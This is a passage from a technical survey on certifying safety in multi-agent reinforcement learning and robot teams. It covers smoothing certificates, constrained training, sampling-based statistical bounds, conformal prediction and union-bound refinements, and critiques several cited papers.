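In *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) extended smoothing to teams, producing what they describe as the first robustness certificate for cooperative multi-agent learning. Treating the team's joint action as a single output gives smaller radii as the team grows. Suppose each of four agents picks its most common action for 90 per cent of noisy copies and one alternative for the rest. The most common joint action then comes up 66 per cent of the time and the runner-up 7 per cent, so with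 σ = 0.1 the radius falls from 0.128 for one agent to 0.093 for the team.

Mu and colleagues instead compute a radius d_i for each agent and use the smallest, D = min_i d_i, for the team. Like the maximum measure, D depends only on the worst agent. If every d_i is correct, no agent changes its action as long as each observation shifts by at most D.

Each d_i comes from samples, however, and may be wrong with probability α. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of N radii is wrong can be as high as min(Nα, 1). With α = 0.01, this is 4 per cent for four agents at one time step. Over 100 steps there are 400 tests, so the bound reaches 100 per cent and gives no guarantee. The standard remedy is to divide α by the number of tests.

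Mu and colleagues consider it too conservative to divide the significance level α by the number of agents, H. They instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false results among the accepted ones. Each agent gets a p-value, which is small if its most common action came up more often than would be likely if that action's true probability were below one half. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the H p-values in ascending order, finds the largest k for which the k-th is at most kα/H, and accepts the first k. With α = 0.01 and four agents whose p-values are 0.002, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, the thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the first three agents pass. Dividing α by four would give every agent a threshold of 0.0025, and only the first would pass.

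D is a guarantee for the team only if every certificate is correct, so the quantity to control is the probability that at least one certificate is false. A low false discovery rate is not enough. If a program certifies 100 agents and exactly one certificate is false in every run, the false discovery rate is only 1 per cent, but the team always contains an agent without a valid radius.

The stricter standard would also have changed the results very little. Mu and colleagues draw 10,000 noisy samples per decision, so dividing α by 400 shrinks the radius by only about 2 per cent for an agent that picks its most common action 90 per cent of the time. An agent fails the stricter test but passes at α = 0.01 only if its most common action comes up in about 51.2 to 52.0 per cent of samples. Its radius would be at most a twentieth of σ, which is hardly worth certifying.

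A second change weakens the statistics further. Mu and colleagues multiply each p-value by an importance factor, which is the team's expected reward from the agent's current action minus the average over the actions it might have taken instead. Giving less weight to unimportant agents is sensible, since a change in their actions may do no harm, but the multiplication lets an agent with a p-value of 0.05 and a factor of 0.1 pass with a value of 0.005, although the evidence about its action is no stronger than before. The factor is also in units of reward, so counting the reward in cents instead of dollars would change which agents pass.

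Agents that fail the test are then left out of the minimum. If two agents have radii of 0.03 and 0.02 and a third fails, the method returns D = 0.02, although the certified radius for the whole team is 0. Removing the evidence for the weakest agent can therefore raise D, and a reader who sees only D could conclude that the team became more robust.

### A lower bound on the team's reward

A changed action may not affect the team's total reward, so Mu and colleagues also bound that total. Their program searches a tree of possible runs. At each step, it follows only the most common action for an agent that passes the test, but tries both the most common and second most common actions for an agent that fails. The certified value is the lowest total reward on any branch. If four agents fail, there are up to 16 branches per step, so the program abandons a branch once its reward exceeds the lowest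 total found so far. This shortcut is valid only if rewards are never negative.

The search can miss actions when agents have more than two to choose from. For an uncertain agent, the certified radius guarantees only that its two most common actions keep a combined probability of at least one half. After a shift, they could have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 while a third action has 0.5. The smoothed policy would then choose the third action, which the tree does not include.

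Mu and colleagues tested teams of two agents in a game called Checkers and teams of four in a game called Switch, with α = 0.01. They trained the teams in two ways: VDN adds up the agents' estimates of future reward, while QMIX combines the estimates with another network. To check the bounds, they also measured the reward while an attack perturbed the observations:

| Team | σ | Certified radius | Certified reward | Reward under attack |
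|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, VDN | 0.10 | 0.0309 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
| Checkers, QMIX | 0.10 | 0.0384 | 19.96 | 19.96 |
| Switch, VDN | 0.03 | 0.0147 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Switch, VDN | 0.10 | 0.036 | 14 | 14.4 |
| Switch, QMIX | 0.10 | 0.038 | −20 | −20 |

If the certified reward is valid, the true worst case lies between the last two columns. For the VDN team in Switch with σ = 0.10, the bound is at most 0.4 too low. With σ = 0.06 the bound is looser, with a certified reward of 14.4 and a reward of 19.4 under attack. The paper gives a radius of 0.284 for that case, which must be a misprint. Even if all 10,000 samples agreed, the radius could be at most about 0.20, and 0.0284 would fit the neighbouring values. The last row shows that a team can have a tight bound and still perform badly.

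The later exact method of Hosseini and colleagues has no sampling error and covers every action, but it handles only small networks over a few steps.

### Counting unsafe inputs

Both approaches concern the worst input within some region. The violation rate, one of the agent costs described earlier, instead measures the share of inputs in the region that violate the property.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* gives an exact method for counting a network's unsafe inputs that needs only an ordinary yes-or-no verifier. The program uses the verifier to check whether a region contains any unsafe input, and then whether it contains any safe one. If the region contains only one kind, the program records its size. Otherwise it cuts the region in half and repeats both checks on each half. In the paper's example, a network has two inputs, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01, and its output should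 never be negative. The method finds violations for 8,951 of the 10,201 input pairs, a violation rate of 87.7 per cent.

This method soon becomes too slow because the problem itself is hard. Finding a single violation is already NP-complete. Counting them all is #P-complete, so a fast method for it could also be used to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. An earlier construction turns any such formula into a network where each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one unsafe input. Counting the unsafe inputs therefore counts the satisfying assignments, which is known to be #P-complete. No known method solves such problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size.

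The paper's approximate method, CountingProVe, repeatedly cuts the region in two and keeps one half at random. After s cuts, the remaining region is small enough for the program to count the violations exactly, and it multiplies that count by 2^s. The result is correct on average, because each random choice keeps half the violations in expectation. A single estimate can be far too high, so the program divides it by 2^β, repeats the procedure t times and keeps the lowest result. The chance that this result exceeds the true number is at most 2^(−βt), or about 0.1 per cent for β = 1 and t = 10. This gives a lower bound on the number of violations, but a safety certificate needs an upper bound. Applying the same method to the safe inputs and subtracting the result from the total number of inputs provides one.

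For a team, the analyst can compute a rate for each agent and take the largest if the rule concerns only one agent's inputs and outputs. A rule about collisions depends on several networks at once, and three agents with 10,201 possible inputs each have about a trillion input combinations. A rate also applies only to the exact network the analyst examined. Corsi and colleagues, who compute a version of this rate by bound propagation and repeated splitting, found that unsafe regions moved unpredictably as training continued.

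### Building limits into training

Engineers can also try to make the agents safe while they learn. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, formulate this as a constrained Markov game. All agents share one reward, but each agent i has its own cost C_i and its own limit c_i:

E[ Σ_t γ^t C_i(s_t, a_t^i) ] ≤ c_i for every agent i

An agent's immediate cost depends on the state and its own action. Other agents' actions affect its later costs by changing the state. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light. The other cars may not be in immediate danger, but the resulting traffic can soon endanger them.

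Setting one limit per agent is a maximum-type requirement, but the limits apply to expected costs, averaged over starting states and chance, so they do not bound the worst-case cost. Gu and colleagues prove that if agents update their policies one after another in small enough steps, the policies satisfy all the limits after each update and the reward never falls. The proof uses quantities that depend on every state, which practical versions of the algorithm estimate from samples.

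Separate limits are awkward when the team causes harm jointly. If three robots push a package into an obstacle, it's not clear which robot's limit the violation should count against. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) therefore sets one shared limit on the largest violation at any moment of a run. During training, the team receives a penalty only when a violation exceeds the worst so far, and the penalty equals the excess. If the package overlaps an obstacle by 2, then 5, then 3 centimetres, the penalties are 2, 3 and 0, which add up to the largest violation, 5. The program divides each penalty among the robots in proportion to how strongly their actions at that moment affect the run's safety margin. It computes these effects by differentiating through the simulator.

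They compared this with MAPPO, which ignores the limit, and with MAPPO-Lagrangian, a method from Gu and colleagues that in this test gave every robot the same cost signal. These are the percentages of test runs in the package task:

| Obstacles | Training method | No collision | Goal reached without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MAPPO | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| 1 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.4 | 7.0 |
| 1 | SafeDiSTL | 82.0 | 35.6 |
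| 3 | MAPPO | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 21.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | SafeDiSTL | 17.4 | 3.5 |

Dividing the cost by influence clearly helps with one obstacle, but the package still hits something in 18 per cent of runs with one obstacle and 83 per cent with three. The limit applies to the average of the worst violations, which means many harmless runs can offset a few very bad ones. Zheng and colleagues note that practical training of this kind does not guarantee that every run satisfies the constraint.

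### When some agents' observations are wrong

Training limits also assume that the agents' sensors work. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) bounds how far the team's cost can rise when someone perturbs the observations of m agents, each by at most ε. Unlike a smoothing certificate, this bound allows the agents' actions to change. Each agent has its own cost limit, as in Gu and colleagues' formulation, but the team cost is the sum of the agents' expected costs. A limit on this sum alone would let one agent incur all of the permitted cost.

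The bound rests on two assumptions. First, perturbing an agent's observation by ε changes its action probabilities by at most Lε, for some constant L. Second, changing one agent's action changes the team's expected future cost by at most B, with

B ≤ c_ind · (p + γ/(1 − γ))

where c_ind is a constant, p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step and γ is the discount factor.

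If m agents receive wrong observations, the joint action probabilities change by at most mLε, and changing all m actions alters the future cost by at most mB. Multiplying these bounds shows that one step of perturbation increases the cost by at most 2m²εLB, where the factor of 2 comes from how the proof measures changes in probability. This bound grows linearly with ε but quadratically with m, so Zhu and colleagues infer that perturbing more agents may do more damage than perturbing each agent more strongly.

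The square comes from the proof, though, not from the assumptions. Suppose we perturb one agent at a time. Each perturbation changes that agent's probabilities by at most Lε, and the agent's action changes the cost by at most B, so each perturbation adds at most 2εLB. All m together add at most 2mεLB, which is linear in m.

For perturbations that continue throughout a run, the paper multiplies the one-step bound by 1/(1 − γ) and adds a term that grows with m³ε². This term is also unnecessary, because an appendix bounds the effect of a perturbation lasting K steps without it, even as K grows without limit.

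Even without it, the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.06 and both constants equal to 1, the bound on the cost increase from a single perturbed agent is about 1,190. If the team cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100.

Zhu and colleagues also measured costs in a simulation in which six agents control two robot hands. They perturbed the observations of randomly chosen agents with ε = 0.06, using an attack designed to raise the safety cost. The average costs per run were:

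| Training method | No agents perturbed | 1 agent | 2 agents | 3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO (Gu and colleagues' main algorithm) | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 |

If the increase in cost grew quadratically with the number of perturbed agents, it would be nine times as large for three agents as for one. For MACPO, the increase is 63.7 with three agents and 40.4 with one, a ratio of 1.6. The highest ratio is 3.2, for WCMASAC. Costs varied widely between runs (the standard deviation for MACPO with three perturbed agents is 41.5), and a stronger attack might do more damage, so these figures do not rule out faster growth in the worst case.

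The task reward did not fall below its normal level in any of these tests, so an operator who monitored only the hands' task performance would have noticed nothing. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the predicted safety cost with the observed one while the system runs.

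## What can be guaranteed from sampled runs?

Exact methods cannot handle a large neural policy in a detailed simulator, but an engineer can run the policy a thousand times and count the crashes. Sampling does not require access to the network's weights or a model that a solver can process. However, the simulator must draw the floor, starting positions and sensor noise from a probability distribution, and the results hold only for that distribution.

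Sampling can bound the probability of a bad outcome under the sampled conditions, but never the worst case over all scenarios. In the earlier example, the robot driving down an aisle had a worst-case crash probability of 0.5, which occurred when the floor stayed wet. If a simulator instead tosses a fair coin at every step to make the floor wet or dry, the robot crashes in about 21 per cent of runs, and more runs will only confirm that figure.

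### Counting failures

Statistical model checking estimates a probability from random simulations and gives a statistical guarantee for the estimate. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) call a method sound if its confidence intervals contain the true value at least as often as claimed, whatever that value is. They found that many tools use unsound methods.

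The Clopper–Pearson bound is sound and comes directly from the binomial distribution. Suppose k out of n independent runs fail. The upper bound at confidence 1 − δ is the failure probability p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j) = δ

If no run fails, this reduces to (1 − p)^n = δ. With δ = 0.05 and n = 299, p is just under 0.01. About 300 clean runs therefore support the claim "below 1 per cent" at 95 per cent confidence. As a rule of thumb, the bound after n clean runs is 3/n, so a claim of "below 0.1 per cent" takes about 3,000. A single failure raises the number of runs needed for the 1 per cent claim from 299 to 473. (Budde and colleagues give the two-sided version, which splits δ between a lower and an upper bound and needs 368 clean runs.)

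The textbook alternative, the Wald interval, is centred on the observed failure rate, and its width is based on the normal curve. After 100 runs without a failure, the interval contains only 0, which would mean that the system cannot fail. But a system that fails in 1 per cent of runs has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 runs without a failure.

A sound formula can also fail if the analyst decides when to stop by looking at the results. Suppose an analyst plans 299 runs but, if one fails, continues to 473 in the hope of seeing no more failures. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, the analyst will wrongly certify that it is below 1 per cent 7.6 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. Budde and colleagues warn that even Clopper–Pearson intervals become unsound if the analyst recomputes them after every run and stops once they are narrow enough.

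For a team, the analyst can count a run as a failure if any robot fails. The bound then applies to the probability that at least one robot fails, and therefore also to each robot's own probability of failing. But 299 runs with ten robots count as 299 independent tests, not 2,990, because robots in the same run share a floor and a radio channel, and one robot's mistake can affect the others.

If the list of scenarios is short, the analyst can test each one separately and take the largest bound. With three floor conditions, the union bound allows each test an error of 5/3 per cent, which requires 408 clean runs per condition. The result covers only those three conditions, not intermediate ones.

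Expected costs are harder to bound than probabilities. A crash that costs a million and happens once in 10,000 runs adds 100 to the expected cost, but a sample of 300 runs will probably not include one. Without an upper limit on the cost of a run, no sampling method can guarantee a bound on the expected cost. If runs have a fixed length, multiplying that length by the highest possible cost per step gives such a limit.

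*Probabilistic verification of decentralized multi-agent control strategies*, by Pallottino, Bicchi and Frazzoli, is an early use of sampling for decentralised control. They studied a roundabout traffic policy in which each vehicle reacts only to its neighbours, and proved that the vehicles never collide if they start far enough apart. They could not prove that every vehicle eventually reaches its destination, but conjectured that this holds if the destinations are not too crowded. They tested the conjecture on 27,000 random layouts with ten vehicles, and every vehicle arrived in time in every run.

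The number of runs was chosen with the Chernoff bound, which requires about ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs to estimate any probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. For an accuracy of 1 per cent at 99 per cent confidence, this is about 26,500 runs. The formula covers failure rates near one half, where estimates vary most, so it requires more runs than necessary when none fail. With the exact bound, 459 clean runs are enough to show a failure rate below 1 per cent at 99 per cent confidence, and 27,000 clean runs support a rate below 0.02 per cent. The test does not prove the conjecture, because the layouts that cause a deadlock might be too rare for random sampling to find.

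### Turning scores into limits

Conformal prediction fixes an acceptable error rate and finds a limit that the system will rarely break, rather than fixing a limit and estimating how often the system breaks it. Suppose an engineer wants to know how far a robot strays from its predicted path. In each of 19 test runs, the engineer records the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions as the run's score. If a twentieth run takes place under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding all the others, so the largest of the first 19 scores is a limit that the next run will stay within with probability at least 95 per cent.

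With n calibration runs and an error rate of α, the limit is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. *Conformal Koopman Certificates for Nonlinear Multi-Agent Consensus on Time-Evolving Graphs* (2026) gives an example with n = 200 and α = 0.1, where the limit is the 181st smallest score. If the formula gives a rank above n, there are too few runs and the limit is infinite.

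The argument requires the old and new scores to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this, but runs in which the robot's tyres gradually wear out do not. Nothing else about the distribution matters, and the prediction model can be arbitrarily bad. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that the guarantee always holds but is useless if the score is poor. For example, a model that often misplaces the robot by five metres gives a valid limit of about five metres. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls the score function the most important choice in the method.

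The 95 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets, so a set of 19 runs with unusually low scores can produce a limit that is too low. If the scores vary continuously, the chance that the next run stays within the limit is below 95 per cent for 38 per cent of such sets, and below 90 per cent for 14 per cent of them. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows how to choose a rank that achieves the target with a stated confidence. If the limit is the largest score, the condition is (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, where α is the error rate, n is the number of runs and 1 − δ is the confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, an error rate of 5 per cent takes 59 runs instead of 19. An error rate of 1 per cent takes 299, as in the zero-failure test, because the calculation is the same.

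The guarantee also averages over conditions. Vovk gives the example of a predictor whose overall error rate is 5 per cent but which is wrong for 10 per cent of men and no women. Similarly, if 5 per cent of runs are on a wet floor, a robot could exceed its limit in every one of them. Calibrating separately for wet and dry floors solves this if there are enough runs of each kind.

Vovk proves that if a method's guarantee holds for every possible distribution and at every individual value of a continuous quantity, such as the exact starting position, its bounds will usually be infinite. A finite bound for every starting position therefore needs a further assumption, for instance that a small change in position has only a small effect.

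### Covering a whole team

Suppose ten robots each have a score, and the operator wants at most a 5 per cent chance that any robot exceeds its limit. The analyst can use the union bound and calibrate each robot separately at an error rate of α/n, which is 0.5 per cent for α = 5 per cent and n = 10. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the same correction for predictions with several outputs. The analyst can also take the largest of the ten scores in each run and calibrate a single limit on these maxima. Calibrating on the k-th largest score instead allows up to k − 1 robots to exceed the limit.

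These are the smallest numbers of team runs that give a finite limit. In the last column, the target holds with 95 per cent confidence over the calibration runs:

| Score used for calibration | Guarantee for the next run | On average | With 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot's own, at 0.5% | No robot exceeds its own limit | 199 | 1,058 |
| Largest in each run | No robot exceeds the shared limit | 19 | 59 |
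| Second largest in each run | At most one robot exceeds the shared limit | 19 | 59 |

The number of runs needed grows with the size of the team when each robot has a separate limit, because each limit then lies further out in the tail of that robot's distribution. Scoring each run as a whole removes this dependence on team size, although the largest score tends to rise as robots are added.

Run-level scores also allow any dependence between the robots. Taking the largest of the ten scores gives each run a single score before ranking, and the proof requires only that the runs be exchangeable. The calibration data therefore reflect how often the robots go wrong together. If a weak radio signal disrupts all ten at once, the largest score is high in those runs and ordinary in the rest, so the limit need not be much higher than for one robot. The union bound would still set each robot's limit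 at the score it exceeds in only 0.5 per cent of runs.

A shared limit can be too loose for most agents. If nine robots stray by a few centimetres and an old one by half a metre, the old robot determines the limit for all ten. In *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put the errors of all agents and time steps on a common scale before taking the largest. After calibration, the limit can be converted back to each agent's own scale.

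In *Max-Rank*, Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2023) put the agents on a common scale by ranking each agent's scores across the calibration runs. They record the highest rank that any agent has in each run and choose a cut-off from these highest ranks. Each agent's limit is its own score at the cut-off rank. They present this as controlling the chance of any error, but it can fail badly when there are few runs. With 19 runs and α = 5 per cent, the cut-off is rank 19, so every robot's limit is its own highest score. If the ten robots are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds its limit in the next run is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. The method can fail because the ranks come from the calibration runs alone, so the new run is not exchangeable with them. Ranking both the calibration scores and the new scores against a separate set of earlier runs would restore the guarantee.

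Assuming independence helps little here, as in the earlier example of ten agents. *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (Muthali, Shen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the vehicles around a self-driving car act independently given the past, which allows an error rate of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n) for each vehicle. For ten agents and a total error rate of 5 per cent, this is 0.512 per cent each instead of 0.5, which would reduce the 199 runs in the table above to 195. If the assumption is wrong, the total error is still at most 5.12 per cent.

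### When new margins change the behaviour

The methods in both earlier papers protect one robot or car among others it does not control. Yu and colleagues also assume that the others do not react to it. That assumption is unrealistic in a cooperating team, because robots that learn their predictions are off by 30 centimetres will keep further apart, take different routes and push their neighbours onto different routes too. The calibration runs then no longer represent the system, and the prediction errors may be larger on the new routes.

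*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) deals with this problem for a single robot by enlarging the limit to allow for each change of policy. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the idea to teams whose robots compute the limits without a central computer.

The method scores each robot by its largest error during a mission, such as the difference between its predicted and actual acceleration. Robots of the same class, for example all the drones, share a margin, which is the error their controllers allow for. The user decides how many robots of each class may exceed the margin. If one out of five may, the class's score for the mission is the second largest of the five robots' scores. The tolerated robot can differ from mission to mission.

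After a batch of M missions, the method picks a limit q from the M mission scores using Vovk's rule. With M = 300, an error rate of 10 per cent and 90 per cent confidence, q is the 278th smallest score, while the ordinary conformal formula would give the 271st. The new margin must then satisfy

r_new ≥ q + κ · |r_new − r_old|

where the sensitivity κ is a bound on how much the mission score can rise per unit of change in the margin. (With several classes, the distance covers all their margins, since a change in the drones' margin also affects the ground vehicles.) The method chooses small margins that satisfy this condition and then runs the next batch.

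One update can close at most a fraction 1/(1 + κ) of the gap between the current margin and q, so the margins can shrink faster when κ is smaller. If the current margin is 1.5 and q is 0.9, the margin can fall to 1.04 when κ = 0.3, but only to 1.45 when κ = 10. If κ is 1 or more and q is above the current margin, no new margin qualifies. The robots then return to their initial margins, which the proof assumes are already large enough.

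The robots find q by exchanging messages with their neighbours. Each holds some of the scores and a running estimate of q. In every round, it averages its estimate with those of its neighbours, then moves the result slightly up or down depending on how many of its own scores lie below its estimate. The estimates converge to q but may still be too low when the robots stop. So the robots agree on a candidate and count how many scores in the whole team are at or below it. If there are too few, they try the next larger score, and they repeat this until the count is high enough. This ensures that the final value is never below q, however early the averaging stopped.

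In a test with 200 scores spread over 40 robots, the true value was 3.414. Individual estimates sometimes fell below it, but the final bound never did with 2, 8 or 24 neighbours per robot and 25, 100 or 1,000 rounds of averaging. More rounds generally brought the bound closer to the true value.

For each class, Cherenson and Panagou prove that the next mission stays within the new margin with at least the target probability, at the stated confidence over the calibration missions. The robots within a mission may depend on each other in any way, but the missions must be independent. A joint guarantee for two classes uses the union bound again, so two targets of 90 per cent guarantee at least 80 per cent for both. The confidence applies to each update separately. If each of ten updates has a 10 per cent chance of a misleading batch, the union bound gives no assurance that all ten were sound.

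Tolerating failures also weakens the guarantee for individual robots. If at most one of five robots exceeds its margin in at least 90 per cent of missions, a robot picked at random stays within its margin with probability at least 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. For a particular robot, the guaranteed probability is zero, because the same one could fail every time. A limit on the second largest score therefore does not bound the maximum measure when the agent cost is each robot's probability of exceeding its margin.

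### Three simulated teams

Cherenson and Panagou tested the method in three simulations, with a target of 90 per cent for each class:

| Task | Robots per mission | Allowed to exceed the margin | Missions per update | Updates | κ for the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a load | 3 light and 3 heavy drones | None | 500 | 5 | 0.106 and 0.324 |
| Flying and driving in formation | 3 ground vehicles and 3 drones | 1 ground vehicle | 300 | 10 | 9.4 and 10.3 |
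| Tracking a target | 5 ground vehicles and 5 drones | 1 of each | 300 | 10 | 1.6 and 11.6 |

In the first task, three light and three heavy drones share the weight of a load, and the score is the largest difference between the commanded and actual force. The margins for the light and heavy drones both started at 1.5 newtons. After five updates, they were 0.159 newtons for the light drones and 1.481 for the heavy ones. All three light drones stayed within their margin in 99.93 per cent of missions, and all three heavy drones in 96.11 per cent. With margins of zero, both figures were 0 per cent, but this comparison means little because any error exceeds a margin of zero. Compared with zero margins, the average largest position error fell from 10.5 to 7.7 centimetres, while the typical error (root mean square) rose slightly, from 5.3 to 5.6 centimetres.

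In the formation task, teams of six robots moved around obstacles in a circular formation, and the score was the error in predicted acceleration. Without the correction for changes in behaviour (κ = 0), coverage, the share of missions within the margin, fell below the 90 per cent target, and fewer robots avoided collisions after the first update. With the correction, the margins shrank and coverage stayed above 90 per cent for both classes. In another variant, where each robot calibrated its own margin and ignored changes in the others' margins, coverage for the drones fell below the target after the fifth update.

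In the tracking task, each robot estimates a moving object's position and draws an ellipse that should contain it. At least four of the five robots in each class had to keep the object inside their ellipses for the whole mission. The method reduced the ellipses' average area and kept coverage above 90 per cent. The version without the correction did not consistently reach the coverage target. When robots calibrated alone, they drew smaller ellipses, but coverage for the ground vehicles briefly fell below the target.

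The guarantee is strongest for the load-carrying task, where Cherenson and Panagou derive κ from the drones' dynamics and known limits on the force errors. In paired simulations with the same random disturbances but different margins, the scores never changed faster than κ allows. For the other two tasks, they state the values of κ without deriving them, so those results are evidence that the method works in simulation, not a guarantee. Deriving κ also requires bounds on how the robots affect one another, and sampling was supposed to remove the need for that kind of knowledge.

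## How far above the true risk do the bounds lie, and how can the gap be narrowed?

Most of the shortcuts that make a bound computable also make it conservative, but they do not all affect the same measures. The table assumes that the agent cost is a violation probability or an accumulated cost:

| Source of conservatism | Maximum measure | Sum measure |
|---|---|---|
| Adding worst cases that cannot occur together | Unaffected | Too high |
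| Treating the other agents as one coordinated enemy | Too high | Too high |
| Ignoring dependence between agents' failures | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Over-approximating what each agent can do | Too high | Too high |
| Letting errors compound over time steps | Too high | Too high |

The first row follows from the inequality chain and is why the three delivery robots scored 12 minutes instead of 7. Dependence between agents affects neither measure, because both use only each agent's own probability or expected cost. It matters when an operator uses the union bound to estimate the chance that at least one agent fails.

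### Measuring the gap

The true measure lies between the worst result an analyst can find and the certified bound. The analyst can search for bad scenarios with random tests, an optimiser or an attack designed to worsen the result. According to Garg and colleagues, some optimisers are, under certain assumptions, sure to find the worst case eventually, but most search methods are suited only to testing.

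The search must stay within the scenarios that the certificate covers, and it must allow for scenarios that look worse than they are by chance. If an analyst tries 1,000 scenarios with 100 runs each, and the true failure rate is 1 per cent in all of them, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one scenario will show five or more failures. The analyst should therefore rerun the scenario that looked worst and use a lower confidence limit from the new runs.

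A narrow bracket shows that the bound is nearly tight. A wide one could mean that the bound is loose or that the search missed a worse case, so it proves neither that the system is dangerous nor that it is safe. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from game theory, using a solver that returns both the best solution it has found and an upper limit on what any solution could achieve. In three-player games with up to 15 actions per player, the two values usually agreed. With up to 130 actions, the lower value was more than 70 per cent of the upper one on average. At 140 actions the ratio dropped almost to zero because the solver returned a very high upper limit. The games had hardly changed, so the solver caused the wide bracket. The limit was presumably above 1, the highest payoff in these games, and therefore looser than the limit already known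 without any calculation.

If only chance remains in the scenario, simulation can estimate the true value directly. Jarne Ornia and Mazo did this in *Robust Event-Driven Interactions in Cooperative Multi-agent Learning* (2022) for two predators chasing a prey on a 10×10 grid. Each predator sees its own position and the prey's, and relies on messages for its partner's. To send fewer messages, a predator reports its position only after moving more than a certain distance from the last position it reported. The method sets this distance so that acting on old information should reduce expected future reward by at most α at each step.

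With a discount factor γ of 0.97, a loss of α at every step adds up to α/(1 − γ), or about 33α. (The paper prints γ/(1 − γ), which is slightly too small.) The bound also includes an allowance for errors in the distances, which the method learns from samples. These are the average rewards:

| α | Guaranteed | Observed | Messages per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant communication) | – | 2.72 | 21.5 |
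| 0.4 | −13.61 | 2.72 | 19.1 |
| 0.5 | −19.67 | 1.62 | 16.8 |

At α = 0.4 the bound allows a loss of 16.33, but the simulations show no loss at all. For comparison, a team that collided at every step would score about −33. Most of the gap arises because the bound adds up the full loss at every step, forever. Jarne Ornia and Mazo point out that their method also checks every state within the chosen distance, including states the predators may be unable to reach. This makes the permitted distances too short, so the predators send messages they don't need.

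### Subtracting failures that coincide

The union bound counts a run in which three agents fail three times. Knowing how often pairs of agents fail together allows an analyst to remove some of this double counting. Draw the agents as points and link them into a tree, which is a connected network without loops. If p_i is the probability that agent i fails and p_ij the probability that i and j both fail, then

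P(at least one agent fails) ≤ Σ_i p_i − Σ_(i,j) in the tree p_ij

This is the Hunter–Worsley bound. It holds because every run with a failure is counted at least once. If k agents fail in a run, with k at least 1, the first sum counts that run k times. The tree has at most k − 1 links among those agents, because more would create a loop, so the second sum removes at most k − 1 of the counts. With a loop, the bound could fail. For example, if three agents linked in a triangle always failed together, each run in which they failed would be counted 3 − 3 = 0 times.

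Suppose ten agents each fail with probability 1 per cent, and the two agents in each of the nine linked pairs fail together with probability 0.5 per cent. The union bound is 10 per cent, and subtracting the joint probabilities for the tree's nine pairs lowers it to 10 − 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 per cent. These figures are consistent with any true probability from 1.5 to 5.5 per cent, so a tighter bound would need more information.

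The gain is small if every pair of agents fails independently. The probability that both agents in a pair fail is then 0.01 per cent, and the bound falls only to 9.91 per cent. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) proves that the tree bound is the best possible in this case, and that the union bound is at most a third higher.

Any spanning tree gives a valid bound, and the best bound comes from the tree whose links have the largest total joint probability. *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* (2017) describes a greedy search for this tree that repeatedly adds the link with the highest joint probability among those that would not close a loop. This search always finds the best tree, although the survey calls its result sub-optimal.

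The tree bound also requires joint failure probabilities for pairs of agents. Ten agents have 45 pairs, but nine are enough if the analyst fixes the tree in advance. Overestimating a joint probability makes the bound too low, so the analyst needs lower bounds on the joint probabilities and upper bounds on the single ones. Most certificates supply only upper bounds. *Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables* (2019) mentions an efficient method for finding the best bound when only lower limits on the joint probabilities are available. Those limits must hold in every scenario. If agents fail together when the radio signal is weak but separately on a wet floor, the joint probabilities from the weak-signal scenario cannot reduce the bound for the wet-floor scenario.

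The same idea works for time steps. Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, study a robot that follows a planned path but drifts off it because of random noise. They want the probability that it ever hits an obstacle. A robot inside an obstacle at one step is likely to be there at the next, so these events are strongly dependent. For 100 random paths, they compared several bounds with the results of 100,000 simulated runs per path:

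| Method | Average error in percentage points | Seconds per path |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound | 40.59 | 0.01 |
| Best tree | 8.63 | 2.41 |
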